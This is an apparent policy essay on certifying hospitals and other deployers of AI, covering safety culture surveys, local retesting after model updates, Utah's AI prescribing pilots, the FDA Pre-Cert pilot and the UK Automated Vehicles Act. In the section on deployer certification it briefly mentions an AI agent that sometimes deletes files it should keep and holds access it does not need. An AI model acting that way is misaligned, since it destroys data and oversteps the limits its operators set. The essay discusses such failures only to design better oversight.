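The staff in these studies generally had little to gain from a high score. If a certificate depended on the score, they would have a reason to answer favourably, and the correlations might shrink. Suppose accreditors required 70% positive answers, and honest answers would give one hospital 80% and another 60%. Managers at the second hospital remind everyone how much the certificate matters, and half of the staff who would have answered negatively change their answers. Both hospitals now score 80%, so accreditors can no longer use the score to tell them apart. The pressure to change answers is stronger at the worse hospital, where honest answers would be most useful.

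Nearly everyone who took the nuclear survey knew the right answer to some of its questions. Staff rated statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and the average for this group of questions was 6.54 out of 7. The answers had no significant link with most of the plants' safety records. People were probably just inclined to speak well of themselves, even though no certificate was at stake. A pass mark could inflate the answers to other questions too.

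Some workers already fail to report injuries because they fear losing incentives, according to a US government audit that Beus and colleagues cite. A worker who hides an injury to keep a bonus would readily give falsely favourable answers on a safety culture survey too.

Managers could also influence who answers. In the studies that Vikan and colleagues reviewed, response rates ranged from about 26% to 98%. A manager who sends reminders only to wards where staff are content can raise the score even if every answer is honest. An accreditor can make this harder by choosing the sample itself and collecting the answers anonymously. But staff would still have a reason to answer favourably, because they have an interest in working for a certified hospital.

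The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on inspectors to look for poor safety culture. Its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* explains that the agency strengthened its inspections and performance assessments to do this after damage to a reactor vessel was discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. If inspectors find a worker doing maintenance without an approved order, for example, they can also record an underlying weakness, such as poor control of work. Under the rules that Morrow and colleagues describe, four findings with the same underlying weakness within a year become a theme, and the NRC steps in if it doubts that the plant is dealing with it. A plant can't resolve these findings by coaching its staff on a questionnaire.

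Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, mocks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2011 policy statement for praising positive safety cultures without requiring anyone to have one. The complaint is fair, but a rule requiring a good culture would need a way to measure culture, and a compulsory survey score would be a bad measure.

### Using a survey to find weak wards

Defenders of surveys can reply that even an imperfect forecast helps managers decide where to look first. Suppose a health service has 1,000 wards and the correlation between culture and harm is −0.3. If it visits the 100 wards with the lowest scores, it will find about 22 of the 100 most harmful ones, compared with 10 if it picked at random. It would still miss the other 78. But the survey costs little, and visiting a good ward by mistake does no great damage, whereas wrongly refusing it a certificate might.

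The individual answers may also be more useful than the total. A manager who learns that only 45% of staff feel free to question their superiors has a specific problem to work on. In 62 American emergency departments, a better safety climate was associated with staff catching more errors in time, but not with fewer preventable injuries. Among the topics that Beus and colleagues examined, managers' commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. A shorter survey focused on that commitment might predict injuries almost as well.

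This use depends on honest answers, so it conflicts with using the score to award a certificate. An accreditor could avoid the conflict by requiring hospitals to run a confidential survey and then asking what they did about their weakest wards, without needing to see the scores.

### Surveys about AI

A survey about AI could adapt many of the existing questions. For example, a question about whether staff feel free to question a senior doctor could become one about whether they feel free to overrule the X-ray program. The nuclear results are a good reason to write such questions instead of relying on a general survey. If nuclear safety questions don't reliably predict ordinary accidents in the same plant, a hospital's answers about hand-washing and shift changes may not predict much about how its radiologists use AI.

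Staff may know less about AI errors than about other dangers. Factory workers see accidents and adjust their opinions, which explains part of the link between survey scores and injuries. Radiologists seldom learn of the tumours they missed, so they could be confident that their department uses AI safely and be wrong. Questions about what people do, such as when they last overruled the program, should be more informative than questions about whether they trust it.

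Buyers should also be careful with the word "validated", which researchers often use to mean that a survey's questions fit together and that people answer them consistently. The nuclear questionnaire scored 0.98 out of 1 for consistency, yet it explained only 7% to 21% of the variation even in the measures it was significantly linked to. An AI readiness survey could pass the same test without anyone having compared its scores with errors. The two school projects behind Legara and colleagues' readiness framework didn't make that comparison.

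To test whether an AI safety culture survey predicts harm, researchers would have to collect the answers before counting the errors. If they could measure each hospital's true error rate, they would need about 85 hospitals for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. In practice they would have to estimate that rate by counting events such as missed cancers. If the average hospital misses six a year, and the true rates vary between hospitals by about a quarter, chance variation in the counts would shrink the observed correlation to about 0.16, and a one-year study would need roughly 320 hospitals. The study would also have to finish before anyone made the score a condition of certification, because answers given to gain certification would not mean the same thing.

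## What deployer certification could add to model evaluation

A deployer certificate is worth paying for if it leads the examiner or the deployer to catch failures that a test of the model would miss. The table covers seven ways that AI can go wrong. Its entries are judgements about what a competent examiner could do, not a record of what certifiers have caught.

| Failure | Model evaluation | Deployer certification |
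|---|---|---|
| The model can help someone attack a power grid | Can find the ability before release | Can't find it, and doesn't reach users who never apply |
| Poor accuracy on a hospital's own patients | Finds it only if the test patients are similar | Can require a local test and check the results |
| An update makes the model worse and nobody notices | Can test the new version, if the maker submits it | Can check that the hospital records versions and retests them |
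| An AI agent has access that it doesn't need | Can show what the agent does with such access | Can inspect the agent's actual permissions |
| Staff approve everything the AI suggests | Can measure the tendency in a trial, but not in each hospital | Can examine response times and overrides, or plant test cases |
| Nobody knows where to report harm | Can't find it | Can find it by asking a few nurses |
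| Staff use the AI for something nobody tested | Can state which uses the tests covered | Can find it if the use is in the hospital's inventory |

Only an evaluator can find the dangerous ability, and only someone inside the hospital can find that nurses have nowhere to report harm, but most of the other failures need both checks. In *AI-GRACE*, a proposed method for assessing AI agents, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) point out that the same language model can run a read-only assistant or an agent with authority to change an organisation's records. An evaluator can warn that the agent sometimes deletes files it should keep, but someone still has to check the hospital's settings to see whether the agent can reach the patient database.

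A reviewer who suspects that staff approve everything needs a definition of proper review, and Utah may soon have one. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that the state's AI office posted on 24 November 2026. Under the draft, a clinician must judge each output for the individual patient before it takes effect. Checking a sample doesn't count, and neither does review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time. A reviewer with no medical training could question a log in which one doctor approved 360 outputs in an hour, an average of ten seconds each.

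Doctors may also have legal reasons to agree with an AI. In an experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 56.3% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and 72.9% did when an AI had flagged the bleed. A hospital that wants its radiologists to overrule false alarms has to counter that pressure, and testing the model won't show whether the hospital does.

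### One update, from release to harm

Suppose the maker of the X-ray program retrains it, and the new version misses 20% of lung cancers instead of 10%. An evaluator who runs both versions on 1,000 scans with known cancers will see about 100 misses from the old version and 200 from the new one, and can stop the release that day. If 500 hospitals that each see five lung cancers a month had installed the new version, it would have missed about 250 more cancers a month than the old one. Inspecting hospitals could not prevent that much harm for so little money.

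But suppose the fault affects only images from an old type of portable scanner, and the evaluator's collection contains few such images. The new version passes the evaluation, and a hospital that still relies on those scanners installs it on 1 March.

| Date | What happens | What could catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| February | The maker retrains the program | Model evaluation, if the test scans include the old scanner |
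| 1 March | The hospital receives the new version | A named person who reads the maker's notices and records the version |
| First week of March | Radiologists start to use it | A retest on the hospital's own scans |
| March onwards | The program misses one cancer in five | A radiologist who reads the low-ranked scans carefully |
| Summer | Similar hospitals have the same trouble | Pooled results and incident reports |
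| The next January | The accreditor's reviewer visits | The review itself |

By January the program has missed about five more cancers at this hospital than the old version would have. The reviewer may discover that nobody retested it, but ten months too late. A certificate can therefore prevent this harm only if it leads the hospital to adopt good habits before March, and researchers have found it hard to demonstrate that other certificates have this effect.

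Retesting can be practical even for a small hospital. It may need more than two years to collect the 140 confirmed cancers for a sound local test, but it can reuse them for every later version. Suppose the old version missed 14 of the 140 and the new one misses 28, catching four that the old one missed but missing 18 that the old one caught. Chance alone would produce a change this lopsided less than 1% of the time, so the hospital would have good reason to go back to the old version right away.

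The maker has to let the hospital try the new version before it goes live and keep the hospital's scans out of the model's training data. The collection also includes only cancers that somebody eventually found. If the hospital replaces its scanners, it has to start collecting again.

### Requiring both checks

Britain has decided to check both self-driving vehicles and their operators. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle for automated use, and can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Government guidance, *Automated passenger service permits local authority and transport body roles*, explains that each vehicle will have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its developer or manufacturer. This company must make sure that the vehicle meets the standards and continues to meet them after it is sold. For journeys with no responsible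 person in the driving seat, the Act also lets ministers license operators and keep a public register.

The design of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 suits AI well, because it gives the maker a continuing duty for updates and the operator a separate duty for daily use. But nobody knows yet whether it works, because the Act is not yet fully in force. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, and the consultation on the safety principles closed only in September 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*, the part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026.

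In 2017 the American FDA launched its Software Precertification pilot with nine makers of medical software, to test whether approving an organisation could replace some of the checks on its products. The FDA would appraise a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", then review its products more lightly and monitor how they performed in use.

FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes how staff went back to applications they had already decided and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. A moderately detailed summary raised more questions than it answered. Reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or a detailed report that they could relate to the device. The early appraisals also lacked preset criteria, so their results were too vague to support a decision.

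The FDA concluded that appraising a company could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices, and that those reviews were especially valuable for riskier and novel devices. But it thought appraisals could shorten product reviews, because a company's development methods vary little between products. It ended the pilot in September 2022, saying it needed new legal powers to go further. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* says one expert, who had warned the agency about this early on, felt vindicated. The FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* page still lists the programme as completed.

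The pilot appraised developers, so its results don't transfer directly to hospitals. But a developer's methods influence the software far more than a hospital's do. If appraising the developer can't replace testing the product, appraising the hospital can't either.

In the pilot, the FDA also learned more from figures on how a company's processes performed than from its written procedures. It identified 250 indicators and metrics, in categories such as complaints, defects, releases and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). Someone reviewing a hospital could likewise ask how often it had rolled back an AI tool and how long each rollback took. But the pilot was based on the assumption that good processes lead to safe software, and it didn't test whether companies with better figures harmed fewer patients.

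### Restricting risky uses to qualified deployers

A government or developer could reserve riskier uses of AI for certified deployers and leave ordinary uses open to everyone. Requiring both model evaluation and deployer certification for every AI tool would be excessive, since a program that drafts appointment letters, for example, can do little harm.

Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access to organisations it chose itself, without relying on independent certification, so that they could secure their software. Their head start was short, because on 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

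This arrangement partly answers the objection that certificates don't reach people who never apply, because those people don't get the model. It also makes a certificate more valuable, so a deployer has more to lose by neglecting its duties. But the certificate would have to cover different things from the ones hospitals now seek. A certificate for sensible use of X-ray software doesn't show that a company has what it needs to handle a strong hacking model, such as secure accounts, vetted staff and logs of what staff ask the model to do.

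Restricted access also gets riskier as more organisations qualify. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider use its account. The chance of at least one such breach in a year is about 39% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 500. The developer can cut off a stolen account, unlike stolen weights, but the outsider may do damage first. A small group of users is therefore safer, but it will probably consist of large, well-known organisations, leaving rural hospitals and small utilities to wait for the protection.

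Utah's draft law would restrict uses of AI instead of models. It sorts systems into three classes by what they may do without a clinician's approval. An "assistive" system may draft notes or suggest diagnoses, but a licensed provider has to approve any clinical action. A "directive" system acts before a clinician approves, under an approved written protocol, and an "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Only assistive systems could operate without a special agreement with the state. The X-ray program would probably count as assistive if radiologists promptly read every scan, but that would be less clear if the hospital stopped reading the low-ranked ones. The same software could therefore need an agreement in one hospital and not in another.

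### Certifying one system in one setting

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review that examines an AI system and its user together. An outside examiner first charts who is responsible for what, from deciding to build the system to monitoring it in use. The examiner then interviews people in each role, rates the system against a table of good practice, looks at data and test results, and writes a report recommending improvements.

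Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool that labels business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method finds problems specific to each system, but they carried out both trials themselves, so other examiners may find it harder to use. They don't claim to show that a better process causes better results. Their review is also meant to be constructive, and a certifier who helps a hospital fix its problems may be reluctant to fail it afterwards.

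Cuneo and colleagues cover agents more fully. Their method sets an "operating envelope", which lists what an agent may do and when it must hand a decision to a person. The organisation then rates each safeguard it needs as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. A rating holds only for the version and workload that the organisation tested, so an update can change it from sufficient to not yet demonstrated. The only example so far is a fictional bank, and Cuneo and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether the method improves decisions.

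*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that certifiers should judge deployed systems by their results. It compares ten existing instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act, and finds that none requires evidence that a system benefits anyone. It proposes several levels of certificate, each requiring stronger evidence of benefit than the one below. For the X-ray program, a hospital might earn the basic level with a sound local test and a higher level by showing that patients were diagnosed sooner.

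Papakonstantinou and colleagues are less convincing when they answer the objection that certifying deployers is impractical. They argue that the leading AI developers already produce much of the evidence, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so certifiers mainly need to standardise and verify it. That may be true of Anthropic or Google, but many small hospitals don't test their models, so certifiers would have no test results to verify.

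### Utah's prescribing pilot

The closest working example is a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, in which Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults without an office visit. The AI bases its choice on photographs of the face and structured clinical data. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

Oversight loosens in stages, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes:

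| Stage | Who receives a prescription | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample afterwards, every week |

The number of patients reviewed at each stage limits how low an error rate that stage can establish. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. They therefore disagreed with fewer than four in every 100, but a disagreement matters more if the clinician had spotted an allergy than if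 they preferred another cream.

The legal basis is a 12-month contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It covers only the service that Nolla proposed, and all parties must sign any change to the proposal. Nolla must have the expertise, money and monitoring plan to run the system responsibly. It can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and its advertisements mustn't imply that Utah endorses it. A similar advertising rule could help buyers of certified products, who easily mistake a narrow certificate for general approval.

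Nolla both makes and runs the system, so the state can examine the two roles together. But Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device and whether the FDA has to review it first. If FDA review is required, an agreement with the state can't waive it.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI helps renew existing prescriptions, shows that progress through the stages isn't automatic. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it and recommended suspending the pilot. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, since patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and described each agreement as a controlled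 test of "one particular mode of delivery". *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a practitioner was still authorising every request in November. Nolla worked with the medical board before its launch.

Utah has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Hospitals may learn more from those tests than from the acne pilot, which covers one simple task and is due to end in October 2027. Staged oversight is still sensible because the state can limit the damage while it learns. The results would be more useful if officials decided in advance how many corrected prescriptions would keep the system at its current stage.

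### What the certificate would need

These schemes and the research on older certificates suggest five features for a useful deployer certificate. The evidence that each feature is needed is stronger than the evidence that it would prevent harm.

| Feature | What evidence supports | What still rests on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Names each system, version and use | The FDA found that a general appraisal couldn't replace checks on each device | A hospital that has to name its systems will notice gaps in their supervision |
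| Includes local test results | Four health systems needed four different alarm thresholds for the same sepsis model | Hospitals will act on poor results |
| Requires a new check after an update | Epic's second sepsis model performed differently from its first in all four systems | Hospitals can find a bad update before it does much harm |
| Uses incident data | Raw counts of reports are a poor measure of safety | Investigated and pooled reports will reveal faults sooner |
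| Can be suspended | TRUSTe hardly ever revoked its website seals, and they told users little | Hospitals will take more care if they can lose the certificate |

The easiest change is to name the AI systems that a certificate covers. Utah's draft law would require a hospital to record, for every AI tool, which version is running, which patients it is for, who may act on its output and who is told when it fails. A certifier could publish part of that list so that patients and insurers could check whether the certificate covers a particular tool, such as an X-ray program. The list would also show when a tool's only expert had left.

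A full review after every update would be unworkable, because some developers change their models every few weeks. The hospital could instead rerun its stored cases after each update and call in the certifier only if the results got worse by an agreed amount, or if the system gained a new use or new permissions. Cuneo and colleagues also want new tests to be chosen according to what has changed. If the system were a chatbot that answers in free text, the hospital would need people to grade the answers, which would make each retest more expensive and its results less conclusive.

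Incident data should include how often staff used the system and how hard they looked for errors. Otherwise the certifier will penalise hospitals that report honestly. A certifier could check the figures by examining a random sample of cases itself, as the technicians in Gujarat did with factory chimneys.

Under a voluntary scheme, a hospital could keep using a dangerous program after its certificate is suspended, so it needs its own rule for stopping, and the state needs some power over hospitals that ignore that rule. Utah's draft would enforce its rules through the hospital's licence. Stronger powers may still achieve little by themselves. England's infection inspectors could order hospitals to correct serious breaches, but had no clear effect on MRSA.

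None of these features would help much if the hospital could choose a lenient reviewer, so the certifier would also need independent funding and repeat checks.

### Cost and small hospitals

Certifying each system in each setting multiplies the work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has 20 hospitals with 40 AI tools each, and every review takes two days. The 800 reviews would take 1,600 working days, or about a year for seven reviewers. If the certifier reviewed only the five riskiest tools in each hospital, one reviewer could do it in a year. A certifier should therefore review high-risk tools, such as sepsis alarms, and leave low-risk ones, such as those for appointment letters, to the hospital.

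Small hospitals would pay more per X-ray, because a review costs about the same at any hospital. If testing and certifying the X-ray program costs $20,000 a year, a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year pays 20 cents for each, while a rural hospital that takes 5,000 pays $4. The rural hospital also has fewer cancer cases to test the program on.

Rural hospitals with similar scanners and patients could pool their scans and share one test. A larger hospital or public agency could run it, and each rural hospital would then need to check only what differs locally, such as who answers alarms at night. The certifier would have to confirm that the hospitals are similar.

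Requirements can also harm patients by keeping useful AI away from them. If a rural hospital has no radiologist at night, a program that misses one cancer in ten may still be better than leaving every scan until morning. Utah's prescribing pilots respond to a similar shortage, since some patients struggle to see a clinician. A certifier should therefore compare the hospital's use of AI with the care its patients would otherwise get, rather than with the best hospital in the country. But the comparison has to be honest, because a hospital could use the program as an excuse not to hire a radiologist.

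Voluntary schemes may not stay voluntary for small hospitals. Papakonstantinou and colleagues hope that AI certificates will spread as SOC 2 reports did, after large customers began to demand them from suppliers. If insurers made the same demand of hospitals, rural ones would have to pay even though no legislature had weighed the cost or offered to help. They would also have a reason to buy whichever certificate was quickest and easiest to get.

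### When each certifier relies on the other

Two checks can be worse than one if each examiner relies on the other to cover a risk. The evaluator of the X-ray program may assume that a radiologist reads every low-ranked scan, while the hospital's reviewer assumes that the evaluator has tested the program on scanners like the hospital's. If both are wrong, the hospital can receive two certificates even though some low-ranked scans go unread and the program hasn't been tested on scanners like its own.

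Suppose an evaluator working alone finds 70% of serious faults, and a hospital reviewer independently finds 50%. Together they miss 15%. If the reviewer only files the evaluator's report, they miss 30%, the same as the evaluator alone. If both relax, so that the evaluator finds 50% and the reviewer 20%, they miss 40%, which is more than one careful evaluator would miss with no second check.

The remedy is to write down each assumption and give someone the job of checking it. The evaluator could list the types of scanner in the test and everything hospital staff must do for the results to hold. The hospital's reviewer would check the list on site and report any local failures to the evaluator. The chart of responsibilities that Kim and colleagues use could serve this purpose, provided it covers the maker as well as the hospital.

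Liability could discourage each side from leaving the work to the other. For AI that acts before a clinician reviews its output, Utah's draft would let an injured patient sue anyone with the authority or practical ability to deploy, configure or disable the system, and recover the full amount from any one of them. Nonalgorithmic notes that a hospital that configures such a system might be among those liable. But the rule wouldn't apply to an assistive X-ray program, and it might not cover outside certifiers either, since they don't normally control the systems they examine.

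Reviewers at American hospitals may soon have less information from developers to check. On 28 December 2026, a federal rule will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain that information before they deploy a tool. A large hospital network can refuse to buy until the supplier provides it, but a rural hospital with only one possible supplier has little bargaining power.
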